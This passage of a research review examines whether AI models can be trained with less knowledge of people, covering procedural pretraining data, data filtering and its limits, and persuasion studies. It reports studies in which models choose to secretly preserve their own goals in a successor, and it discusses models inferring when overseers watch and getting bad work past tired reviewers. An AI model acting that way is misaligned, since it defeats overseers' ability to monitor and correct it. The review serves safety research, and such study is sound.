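Other researchers have found savings of a similar size with different generated data. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, used formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules. A language of crossing brackets worked best. Some Swiss German sentences contain similar crossing links, and the researchers think a formal language helps most when it is structured like natural language and is easy for this type of network to learn. Training on strings that repeated themselves did not help, and training on random strings made the model worse than having no first stage.

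They also checked whether the model kept using what it had learned from brackets. After the first stage, they identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. After training the whole model on text, they switched off the other half. The model did better with only the bracket heads than with a random half, especially on grammar. This resembles the overlap between the heads that a finished model uses for beliefs and for Python lists, but here the researchers knew which task had come first.

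Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, wanted data more varied than brackets. They used 12-by-12 grids of cells, each cell in one of ten states, and a small network with random weights determined how the cells changed. Each sequence had its own random network, so a model could predict the next grid only by working out the rule from the earlier ones.

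A first stage of 164 million tokens from these grids lowered the final perplexity of most models by 4–6%. (Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain.) It worked better than a first stage of 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that starts on text first learns shallow patterns, such as which words often appear together, and that the grids offer no such shortcuts. The comparison covered only the first stage, and all the models then had the same long training on human data.

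The table compares the amounts of text in four of these experiments. The last column follows from the savings that the researchers reported.

| Experiment | Weights in the model | Generated tokens | Human text without them | Human text for the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, smaller model | 124 million | 2.1 million | 655 million tokens | 360 million tokens |
| Hu and colleagues | 1 billion | 30 million | 1.63 billion tokens | 1.07 billion tokens |
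| Jiang and colleagues, larger model | 1.3 billion | 82 million | 6.6 billion tokens | 4.4 billion tokens |
| Lee and colleagues | 3 billion | 164 million | 98 billion tokens | 61 billion tokens |

Generated data reduced the human text needed by between a third and a half in each experiment, but the amount still needed grows with the size of the model. The smallest OLMo 2 model, which could not track beliefs, trained on 4 trillion tokens. A 45% reduction would leave 2.2 trillion. Nobody has tested whether the reductions hold at that scale.

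The head start a model gets from generated data can also fade with further training. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) produced data by passing random characters through networks with random weights, which turned noise into partly predictable strings. A model trained only on these strings predicted Wikipedia and computer code better than chance, and better than a simple statistical method that counted which characters followed which in the same passage. When Bloem then trained it on Wikipedia, it reached a given level of performance about a million examples sooner than a model that started from random weights, but both ended up at about the same level.

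### Training without any human data

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) went furthest in replacing human data. The experiment used two networks, a generator and a learner, which both started from random weights. The generator wrote short programs in a minimal programming language, a computer ran them, and the learner tried to predict the output. The language can express any computation, so in principle the generator could find any pattern that a computer can produce.

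Deciding which programs to reward was difficult. If the generator were rewarded for output that was hard to predict, it could produce random bytes, which teach nothing. The researchers instead rewarded programs whose output would change the learner's weights in line with its recent progress. By round 512, the generator had written a program for the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on). In a random sample of 164 million programs, the only recognisable sequences were simpler ones that go up by a fixed amount.

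The learner's predictions of English text, images, speech and music all improved steadily with more self-play, although it had never trained on any of them. A hand-designed grammar still produced better training data for predicting text and code. The learner could also pick up a task from examples in its input. Given pairs of numbers with their sums, it first guessed common values, then copied earlier numbers, and began adding after about eight examples.

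Like ToMnet, this raises the concern that a system could start learning about its users as soon as it interacts with them. However, the evidence so far comes from simple sequences and models with fewer than 25 million weights.

To explain the results, Cowsik and colleagues divide what a model learns from data into two parts. Universal structure is common to many sources, and includes copying, nesting and repetition. Contingent information is specific to one world or one source, such as the spelling of English words. They propose that the loss L depends on both:

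L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

Here N is the number of weights, D_c is the amount of contingent information, and D_u is the amount of universal structure. E is the loss that no amount of data or size would remove, and the other letters are constants. Self-play increases only D_u, so the last term shrinks but the D_c term does not change, however long training continues. The formula is a proposal that fits the results, and the researchers have not measured D_c and D_u separately.

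If they are right, self-play could teach a system what it means for a record to be out of date, but not that people sleep, lie or dislike queuing. The researchers do not see the method as a replacement for natural data. They also let in a little information about the world by choosing settings such as the learning rate based on the models' predictions on web text and DNA. This is the same kind of leak as the judges' choices in Cannell's simulated societies.

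Another way to avoid human text is to work in a field that doesn't need it. In *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction*, Friedemann, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model that reads molecules as strings of characters. They trained it first on procedural data, then on 250,000 molecules, and finally on a smaller set whose properties chemists had measured. When the first stage consisted of reversing sequences, the error in predicting lipophilicity (how readily a compound dissolves in fat) fell by 4.8%. A model that other researchers had trained on about 100 million molecules reduced the error by 5.35%.

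The benefit was less clear on a set of only 642 molecules, where four of the five kinds of procedural data made the predictions worse on average and the fifth improved them by an amount too small to distinguish from chance. As before, shuffling the procedural sequences removed the benefit. Still, the experiment shows that procedural data can help a model that never processes natural language, which is encouraging for systems like Hubinger's STEM AI. The molecular model was far narrower, though, since it could estimate a property of a compound but not propose a use for it.

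### Models that set their own problems

In the experiments described so far, models trained on generated data before human text, but developers can also use generated data afterwards, when they train a language model to reason. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model invent and solve programming problems, while a computer ran the code to check the answers.

Each problem involves a program, an input and an output. Suppose that the program doubles a number and adds one, so an input of 3 gives 7. The model may have to work out the 7 from the program and the 3, find an input that gives 7, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. As the solver, it earns a reward for correct answers. As the inventor, it earns nothing for a problem that it always or never solves. Otherwise it earns 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed, so a problem that it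 solves a quarter of the time earns 0.75.

This training raised the average mathematics score of two models with 7 billion weights by 10.9 and 15.2 points, without any problems or answers from people. But the "zero" in the title refers only to this last stage. The models came from the Qwen and Llama families, and their developers had already trained them on large human-generated corpora, so they could read instructions and write Python before they began inventing problems.

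The results also suggest that the method builds on that earlier training. A version of Qwen with extra training on code began 3.6 points behind the ordinary version in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. Larger models also gained more, with an increase of 5.7 points for the model with 3 billion weights and 13.2 for the one with 14 billion. However, these models differ in capacity as well as in what they learned from text.

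Checking answers by running code gives the model no new information about human raters, but the model keeps what it already knows. The Llama model that Zhao and colleagues used occasionally wrote reasoning that worried them enough that they called for work on safer training.

Systems that invent problems do not have to start from a language model. Cowsik and colleagues cite an exception from 2024, which Gabriel Poesia and colleagues trained from scratch on formal mathematics. Such a system would come much closer to Hubinger's proposal, though formal proofs are among the easiest things for a computer to check.

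### Reasoning apart from knowledge

Some of these researchers hope to teach a model to reason before giving it knowledge. Lee and colleagues would eventually like to do all the main training on generated data, then use a small, carefully chosen body of text to teach the model what words mean. This would suit developers who want to avoid AI systems that model humans. They could choose text about materials and machines, and the model would not need to learn reasoning from people. Shah had thought that learning it from people would be much easier than rediscovering it.

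Some evidence suggests that a model can learn general skills separately from facts about the world. Training on brackets and automata, which contain no such facts, gives a model skills that remain useful when it processes text. Lee and colleagues found that resetting the attention weights after this first stage removed more of the benefit than resetting any other part of the model. They think that attention learns general ways of tracking patterns, while feed-forward layers store knowledge of a particular subject.

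Jiang and colleagues found that attention layers carried most of the benefit of procedural data for pure code, but feed-forward layers mattered more for natural language. Researchers commonly believe that feed-forward layers store facts. Procedural data contains no facts about the world, so what these layers learned from it was useful for language but was not knowledge about the world. A developer therefore could not separate reasoning from knowledge just by keeping one kind of layer and resetting the other.

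The word "reasoning" may also be too strong. The procedural tasks involve copying, matching, sorting and inferring simple rules, which are much simpler than designing a transit system. The grids raised the share of school mathematics problems that a model solved within 32 attempts from 36.6% to only 37.9%. They helped more on a mixed set of reasoning tasks, where the score with four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. In both cases, the model had learned from a large amount of human text before the test, so neither result shows how well it could have reasoned without that text.

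Developers also cannot eliminate the need for text by generating more data. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, the benefit of training on brackets shrank after a certain point, and further training on them did harm. In work on molecules, Friedemann and colleagues found the same for four of five procedural tasks, apparently because the model became too specialised in the procedural task. Gains from the grids with ten states also stopped growing as more data was added, though gains from simpler grids with two states continued to grow. A generator that adapts to the learner may avoid the problem by supplying new patterns, but nobody has tried this with a large model.

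So far, generated data has replaced the first stage of training, up to about half of the text in small models, and the problems in a later stage of reasoning practice. Human text is still the source of a model's vocabulary and facts. It would remain so even under Lee and colleagues' plan, and how much a model learned about people would then depend on which text the developers chose.

### Whether the models knew less about people

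None of these studies tested whether a model trained with generated data knew less about people. Their main measure of success was loss on web text, and two models with the same loss are equally good, on average, at predicting what people write. Knowledge of authors helps with that prediction, as it did in Andreas's toy encyclopedia. A model that matches another's loss with 45% less text may therefore model people just as well. In the additive setting, where a model trains on all the usual text and predicts it better, its model of people could even improve.

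An average can hide differences, however. Cutting text at random would probably reduce a model's knowledge of particular people more than its knowledge of people in general. The opinions of someone who posted only a few times might disappear altogether, but common wants and mistakes appear throughout a corpus, so the model would still encounter them in the remaining text. Most of the arguments about audits and manipulation concern general weaknesses that an overseer is likely to share with others.

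A few of the tests relate to what models know about people. Jiang and colleagues used HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a description, often of someone doing an everyday activity. Procedural training raised the score from 27.6% to 28.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. They also reported better overall results on GLUE, a collection of language tests that includes judging whether a sentence from a film review is favourable. Neither test separates knowledge of people from knowledge of language and ordinary events.

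The story about David and the wine would not answer the question either, at least for the models that started on generated data. The Pythia models still scored at chance on it after training on 300 billion tokens, and the models that started on generated data were later trained on at most about 98 billion tokens of text. A fair test of belief tracking would need a much larger model and far more text.

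Researchers could learn something with fewer resources by measuring loss on different kinds of writing. They could take two models with the same overall loss, only one of which was first trained on procedural data, and compare them on arguments, personal letters, repair manuals and descriptions of landscapes. If the model that started with procedural data were worse at predicting the letters and arguments but better at the manuals, the generated data would have shifted its knowledge away from people. If the two did equally well on everything, the developers would have used less human text without reducing what the model knows about people.

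## Experiments that remove material from the training corpus

Developers who need text written by humans could still try to remove the material about people. They already filter other subjects out of training data, and the main experiments have targeted biology, medicine, hacking and text about AI.

### How a filter works

A filter selects which documents in a corpus a model will train on. The kind that needs the least compute checks documents for words on a list. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to keep models from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon. They had a language model draw up a list of terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the corpus contained too few of these terms to be flagged and passed without further checks.

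A word list can't distinguish a hospital leaflet about pathogens from instructions for modifying them, so the researchers trained a classifier, a small network that estimates the probability that a document covers the unwanted subject. The filter removes every document whose probability is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more unwanted documents but also more harmless ones.

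*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that this classifier caught 98% of unwanted documents (its recall), and that 44% of the documents it caught were actually unwanted (its precision). In a corpus with 1,000 unwanted documents, such a filter would remove 980 of them, along with about 1,250 harmless ones.

Wrongly removing a harmless document matters little if others teach the same thing, though removing many makes a model worse at related subjects. Failing to remove a harmful document can be more serious, because even a few may be enough to teach the model what the developers wanted to withhold. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2 could produce some basic French, even though OpenAI trained it on English documents that only occasionally quoted a French phrase. O'Brien and colleagues therefore chose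 to remove too much rather than too little.

### Dangerous biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed every document that the word list flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage.

The researchers tested the models on a standard set of multiple-choice questions about biology with dangerous uses. A model could score 46% by always picking the longest answer, so they left out questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and compared the probabilities it gave each answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general abilities showed no decline.

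It was also hard to train the missing knowledge into the filtered models. Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on text they choose. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology, over ten times as much as was withstood by models whose knowledge the researchers had tried to suppress after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to restore suppressed knowledge, but it had no such effect on the filtered models because they had no such knowledge to restore.

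However, the filter gave no protection when the facts were in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a layperson could answer after reading the summary of a particular scientific paper. The filtered models did well when given the summary.

Both results look worse when the goal is to filter out information about people. O'Brien and colleagues think resistance to fine-tuning could matter in practice because good text on dangerous biology is hard to get. The documents and test questions they used belong to a collection that cost more than $200,000 to make, whereas text about people costs nothing. Once a model is in use, its users' messages also put some of the missing information into the prompt in every conversation.

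The researchers also tried to give models false beliefs, beyond leaving them ignorant, by training them on deliberately false biology. This often raised the models' scores, perhaps because it taught them the subject's vocabulary. Developers who filter out text about people probably can't rely on replacing it with misleading text to make a model know less.

### Hacking

The largest test of filtering comes from Moonshot, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, so that the model would not extend what freely available AI can do. It then compared the released model with a version trained on the unfiltered data. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks on a hacking test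 and the released model 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes realistic tasks in which the model received a program, its source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Moonshot had noticed this ability growing during training, although nobody had set out to teach it. The company traced it to security material in the general data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning, and removed both while keeping ordinary programming.

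The score rose by 57.2 points from K3 to the unfiltered version and by 47.7 points from K3 to the released model, so about five-sixths of the improvement remained despite the removal. One likely reason is that exploiting a flaw takes much the same skill as fixing one, so ordinary programming practice teaches both. The filter may also have missed much of the relevant material, but Moonshot did not describe its training data in enough detail to tell. The filtering also came late, because K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3 (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*) and kept whatever K3 had already learned.

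Knowledge of people is probably more like knowledge of hacking than knowledge of pathogen biology. A fact about a particular virus appears in few documents, but a model can learn what makes an explanation convincing from any text that explains something.

### Single words and removable weights

Removing whole documents is imprecise, because unwanted material often appears in otherwise harmless ones. Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens, aiming to remove medical content but keep biology. A classifier labelled each token in context, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computing. In the stricter of two methods, they replaced every medical token with a blank marker and never trained the model to predict it.

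The largest model trained with token filtering, which had 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about a thirtieth of the computation. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models. The models with token filtering scored around chance on two medical exams, slightly worse than usual in biology, and normally in other subjects. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

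A filtered model can still recognise the subject it doesn't understand. Probes could identify medical tokens from the filtered models' activity almost as well as from an unfiltered model's, apparently because unfamiliar words stand out. But the filtered models were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. This bears on Garrabrant's hope that overseers could treat any thought about people as a warning. If filtering out material about people had the same effect, a detector might still pick up that a model was thinking about people, but it would have difficulty distinguishing thoughts about flattery from thoughts about grief.

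Shilov and colleagues took a different approach, which lets the model learn the subject and then deletes it. They reserved some attention heads and feed-forward units in each layer for biology and trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia. The procedure depended on the article:

- On a biology article, training changed only the reserved weights.
- On an article that was clearly about something else, the reserved weights were off, so the rest of the network learned to work without them.
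- On an article with an uncertain label, training changed all the weights.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. The resulting model was worse at predicting biology text than models trained on filtered data that were equally good at everything else. It needed about 6% more computation to reach a given level of general performance. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens, the same as for a model trained on data strictly filtered to remove medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well. When a leading method was used to erase the knowledge after training instead, relearning took only 13 million tokens.

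This method's main advantage is that it tolerates bad labels. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. An ordinary filter quickly lost its effect when it missed some Spanish stories. With reserved weights, the missed stories still mostly changed the weights set aside for Spanish, because those weights were already the best at predicting it. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes an earlier version that needed labels for only 20 tokens, such as "influenza" and "vaccine". After the reserved weights were deleted, and even after some retraining on virology, the model's loss was higher by 0.182 on text about dangerous biology and by 0.032 on general educational text.

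Doing the same with "thinks", "wants" and "afraid" might not stop a model from quickly relearning to track people's beliefs, even if the reserved weights attracted everything else about people. Sahin and colleagues found that a language model tracks Alice's outdated belief with largely the same attention heads that it uses for a Python list. Training might build a second copy of this mechanism in the reserved weights, but the copy for Python would survive the deletion, and the model might need little new text to start using it on people again.

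### Text about AI

Filtering is meant to change what a model knows. The closest test of whether it also changes how a model behaves concerns text about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) suspected that models learn to misbehave partly from text about AI systems that misbehave. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained the first on an ordinary corpus. For the second, they dropped the 9.3% of documents that a word list flagged, which removed most discussion of AI, including stories about evil machines. They trained the other two on the ordinary corpus plus about 1% of invented documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

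The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of dilemmas with two options each. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can either make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve the assistant's own. Some dilemmas came from articles and matched situations in the invented documents, while others came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

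| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary amount plus examples of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary amount plus examples of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Removing text changed the model's disposition, but adding good examples changed it much more. Part of the difference remained after post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model made the misaligned choice 34% of the time on the article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained with good examples. Oddly, the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour was better than the ordinary one after post-training. On a set of general tests, filtering lowered the average score by about one point, and adding good examples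 lowered it by two to four.

These small models only chose between two written options, so a real agent with tools might behave differently. The researchers could afford to train each version only once. The filtered model was also trained on everything in the corpus about people who lie, hoard resources and resist being replaced, which may account for some of its remaining 31%.

The good examples often described an AI that considered the harmful option and then rejected it. A model can learn little from such a story unless it understands what the harmful option would achieve. Tice and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that models trained on some toxic text can be easier to make safe. O'Brien and colleagues had found the same contrast, and suspect that filtering suits precise knowledge found in a few documents but not general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with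 harmful requests.

If they are right, removing descriptions of manipulation might keep a model from learning particular techniques, but it would be a poor way to make the model honest. It could even make honesty harder to teach, because developers could no longer show the model someone who sees a chance to deceive and declines it. Kumar and Garrabrant's case does not depend on improving the model's disposition, however, because a system that knew too little to deceive its auditors would be safer whatever it was inclined to do.

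### Why people are harder to remove than pathogens

Every filter described so far selects text by subject. A developer could also filter out material about people, such as novels, letters, forums and psychology textbooks. But people wrote the remaining text too, and learning about them helps a model predict their words, whatever the subject.

Technical text contains traces of the people who write and read it. A repair manual warns against the mistakes its readers usually make. A computer program has variable names chosen to help a colleague, comments in which the programmer apologises for a shortcut, and tests for the errors the programmer expected. A mathematical proof skips the steps its author thinks are obvious, which reveals what a trained person finds easy. None of the filtering experiments measured how much a model could learn about people from such traces. The nearest evidence is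 that GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases scattered through its training data, and traces of authors are much more common than those phrases.

Filtering single tokens would not solve the problem. In the story about David and the wine, the word that teaches a model about false beliefs is "garage". A classifier that used context could blank it out there and leave it in a manual about garage doors. But to be thorough, it would have to blank out every word that depends on what some author or character believes, wants or expects the reader to know, which would leave little text. Rathi and Radford note that even in medicine, some text improves a model's ability without containing medical knowledge, and their classifier isn't designed to catch it.

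A filter also misses more material when its target is larger. Suppose a filter misses 2% of what it should remove from a corpus of 550 billion tokens. If 1% of the corpus is about dangerous biology, 110 million tokens get through, compared with 5.5 billion if half of the corpus reveals something useful about people. Filtering for the larger target would also discard nearly half of the developers' data.

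### Models trained only on old books

A developer can also choose text by its date. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, a model with 774 million weights, trained only on books published between 1880 and 1914. It cost about $1,440 to train. Its prose was less coherent than a modern model's, but it reproduced the style of the period much better. Later, larger models of this kind include Talkie-1930, with 13 billion weights, and TypewriterLM, with about 7 billion weights and a cutoff of 1913.

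A cutoff date can remove facts more reliably than a classifier can. GPT-1914 could learn about computers, antibiotics or anyone born after 1914 only from a wrongly dated book or a modern preface in its corpus. The limit on mutual information guarantees this for a model of any size.

Missing facts are harder to see in a model's loss. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures how many bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, where fewer bits mean better predictions. TypewriterLM needed 1.24 bits for text from before its cutoff and 1.60 for later text, an increase of 30%. But the increase was 42% for Llama 3.1, which has a 2023 cutoff, although far less history was missing from its training data. Text from different periods must also differ in other ways that affect the score.

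Books from before 1914 would still teach a model a great deal of psychology. They include novels about jealousy, guides to salesmanship, trial reports and sermons on vanity, and readers today recognise the people in them. A model trained on them could learn that flattery works, that tired people make mistakes, and that someone who leaves the room doesn't see what happens there. This conclusion is based on the books' contents, and tests of the models themselves would need careful interpretation. GPT-1914 trained on 26.5 billion tokens, while the models that learned to track David's belief needed trillions. If GPT-1914 failed the test, the most likely reason would be its size and the amount of text, not the age of its books.

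A cutoff date for training data changes which people a model learns about. In *Chronologic*, a 2026 test of how well models represent the past, models judged which of several answers came from a given period. Talkie-1930 gave the most accurate probabilities in every category. Some modern models did worse than chance on longer answers because they assigned higher probabilities to answers in modern wording. Talkie had learned how people wrote and thought a century ago, so it would mispredict an overseer from 2026 in some ways, but most of the human weaknesses that a manipulator could use have not changed since then.

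### Withholding facts about the overseers

A more modest aim is to let a model learn about people in general but withhold facts about the particular people and procedures that oversee it. Such facts are precise and appear in few documents, which makes them more like facts about pathogens. Tice and colleagues generally favour adding good examples, but they suggest that developers may still want to filter out detailed discussions of how they monitor a model's written reasoning, because these could help the model work out when someone is watching.

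There is some reason to expect that removing an individual's writing from the corpus would limit what a model learns about them. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, a model rarely recognised people who had not posted in a forum before. An engineer whose writing never entered the corpus should be harder to recognise or imitate. Removing that writing would barely reduce the model's general ability, since no other subject depends on it.

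The protection would be partial. The model would still know that reviewers get tired and trust a confident tone, which may be all it needs to get bad work past them. It would also learn about its graders from the rewards during training. Once deployed, it might find the missing facts in a company's files or on the web, and O'Brien and colleagues' models made good use of facts they had never trained on. Christiano's objection to relying on hidden facts also applies, because a more capable model could infer more of them from the remaining clues.

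Withholding these facts would also make a model less useful for research on oversight. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a solution for dangerous biology that would also work here. A company that keeps its model's weights private could store the sensitive material in a separate database and let the model consult it only when working for trusted users.

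## What frontier systems show about the tradeoff

No developer has built two leading AI systems that differ only in how much they learned about people. Systems from 2025 and 2026 offer some evidence about the benefits and drawbacks of human data, but those trained on different data also differ in size, budget and purpose. Nearly all the best-funded developers train on human text, so text-trained systems would have most of the best results even if some other kind of data were just as good.

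### Mathematical discoveries

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain Lean and its mathematics library, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In September OpenAI had used one of its models to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Both companies build general models that first learn from a large human-generated corpus. Pure mathematics is the kind of work Hubinger had in mind for STEM AI, but general models with extensive knowledge about people produced these results first.

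Human text could have helped in ways that don't involve knowing about people, most obviously by containing the mathematics already known. In August 2026 Anthropic described an earlier attempt by Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which failed but produced a new result on a related question. The company concluded that models like Claude can extend "the impact and reach of mathematicians' ideas". The number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that Claude's result seemed to provide one. So Claude built on human work and probably added something to it.

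A system could in principle rediscover known theorems from the axioms, as AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner sequences in Go, but this might take a very long time. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps from the axioms and each step offers 10 options, which gives 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. If a library of 100,000 known theorems shortens the proof to five steps, with 100,000 options at each step, there are only 10²⁵ sequences. That is still too many to try one by one, but a system that guesses well has a much better chance of finding the proof.

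A system would learn little about people from a library of theorems, except which ones they found worth recording. Developers could supply the library in a formal language and leave out the letters, forums and novels in an ordinary corpus. Nobody knows whether a system could have proved the Riemann hypothesis from formal mathematics alone, because nobody has tried it with comparable resources.

Training on text also lets a model work with mathematicians. Alpöge and Claude found the proof together, and a system that had learned no human language could not have taken suggestions from him in words. After the August result, Claude offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. This took some knowledge of how mathematicians work, which the mathematics did not require.

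The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also weakens the audit argument for keeping human models out of mathematics. The proof runs to more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, and would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day. But a computer has checked every step, so a model of what impresses mathematicians could not help Claude get a false step accepted. People only need to check that the short statement at the top is the Riemann hypothesis. The audit argument is therefore weakest in the field where a system without human models would be easiest to build. Garrabrant's argument about oversight is unaffected, since a system can reason about its overseers while it works on a proof.

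### Science without prose

Several successful scientific AI systems have learned from little or no human prose. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, presented in 2020, predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. It learned from about 170,000 structures measured in laboratories and from large databases of protein sequences. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. AlphaFold 2 shows that a system can be very useful without any model of what people think.

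AlphaFold still depended on people, who spent decades measuring the protein structures it learned from. Their choice of proteins reveals a little about them, such as which diseases they wanted to cure, but hardly anything that would help a system deceive someone. Evo 2, a 2025 model from the Arc Institute, learned from about 9 trillion letters of DNA, including the human genome. It can help predict which mutations cause disease, so it has learned a good deal about human bodies. But it has no human model in the sense that matters here, because it cannot predict what anyone believes or wants.

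AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind announced in January 2024, comes closer to reasoning. Its makers generated random diagrams, had a program deduce everything that followed from them, and traced each conclusion back to the points and lines its proof required. Some of these were not in the theorem's statement, like the extra line a student draws to solve a geometry problem. A network learned from 100 million such examples to suggest what to add when the deduction program got stuck. The system solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, nearly matching the average gold medallist. It learned from no human proofs, but people wrote its deduction rules and translated the problems into its formal language.

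Its successor, AlphaGeometry 2, provides a rare matched comparison. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) describes two networks, each with about 3 billion weights, that trained on generated geometry problems. One started from random weights, and the other had already learned from other mathematical material. The second made better predictions at first, but after 200 billion tokens the two did equally well. In this narrow field, earlier training on mathematics helped the network learn faster but gave no lasting advantage, much like training on human games in Go.

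DeepMind nevertheless went back to text for a broader system, AlphaProof, which solved algebra and number theory problems from the 2024 olympiad. AlphaProof learned from code and mathematical writing, then from proofs that people had written in Lean. It then practised on tens of millions of problems that a language model had translated from ordinary mathematical English. Its rewards came from the proof checker, but people had posed the original problems. A system that practises at this scale needs many worthwhile problems, and human writing is a convenient source of them.

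These systems show that human prose is unnecessary when a field has exact rules or plentiful measurements. However, none of them could have done what Claude did in November. AlphaGeometry cannot even express the Riemann hypothesis, and AlphaFold cannot choose a research question. Their limits may come from their narrow purpose and modest size as much as from their data. The evidence is equally consistent with human text being necessary for general research and with it being only the easiest way to start.

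### Learning from experience alone

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, favors the second view. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue that imitating people cannot take AI far beyond what people already know. They want agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, over months or years. They also point out that imitation passes on mistakes. A system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have attributed physical events to spirits, and would have needed to test its ideas against the world to do better.

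Fortune (2026) reported in January that Silver had left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. The company's plan goes further than the essay, which allows for agents that begin with human data and cites AlphaProof as an early example. Huang and Lin, partners at Sequoia Capital, which has invested in the company, summarise its approach in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "No pre-training. No imitation." The system would acquire everything from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs in "a world built to teach it". In April 2026 the British government's fund Sovereign AI (2026) also announced an investment, citing the aim of learning beyond the limits of human-generated data.

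This is the closest any well-funded developer has come to the kind of training Kumar and Garrabrant suggested in 2019, but the investors are describing what Ineffable hopes to build. They also present training without human data as a way to make discoveries, whereas Kumar and Garrabrant wanted it for safety.

Silver and Sutton claim some safety benefits for learning from experience, but these do not come from ignorance of people. An agent that keeps learning could notice that its behaviour was causing people concern or distress and change course, but it would need a fairly good model of people to do so. Developers could also revise its rewards gradually as problems appeared, and the time needed for physical experiments might slow down a system that was improving itself. They concede that agents acting alone for long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene, and that systems further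 from human ways of thinking might be harder to interpret. Garrabrant had accepted a similar drawback in his debate with Shah.

Such a system's knowledge of people would depend on the world it learns in and the work it later does. One of Silver and Sutton's examples is an agent that follows someone's sleep and exercise for months to improve their health. It could start with no knowledge of people and end up knowing one person extremely well. To keep it ignorant of people, developers would have to give it other work, as Shah's argument about tasks implies.

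A capable system of this kind would also give researchers a control, which tests of text-trained models lack. They could measure how quickly it learned to predict or persuade people after it first encountered them.

### Persuasion

Current models are better than experts at changing people's minds in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The experts could choose their issues, research them in advance, practise for hours and win £1,000 bonuses, but the AI systems were still reliably more persuasive. The AI systems also raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as canvassers from a British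 fundraising firm.

The evidence suggests that this advantage comes from how much information the AI could produce, and how fast, rather than from a better understanding of human weakness. Experts practised against the AI using a coaching tool, which also showed them what it would have said at key moments. After coaching, they still lost to the unrestricted AI, but they could tie with one that had to reply at human speed and in messages of human length.

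The experiment does not show that persuasion can work without a model of people, because both sides had one. Tying with a coached expert is a high standard, and to meet it a system has to know which facts count as reasons, what a listener already believes and when a reply sounds evasive. A system that knew only chemistry could write just as fast without persuading anyone. The experiment explains why the AI beat the experts, but it cannot show how well the AI would have done with less knowledge of people.

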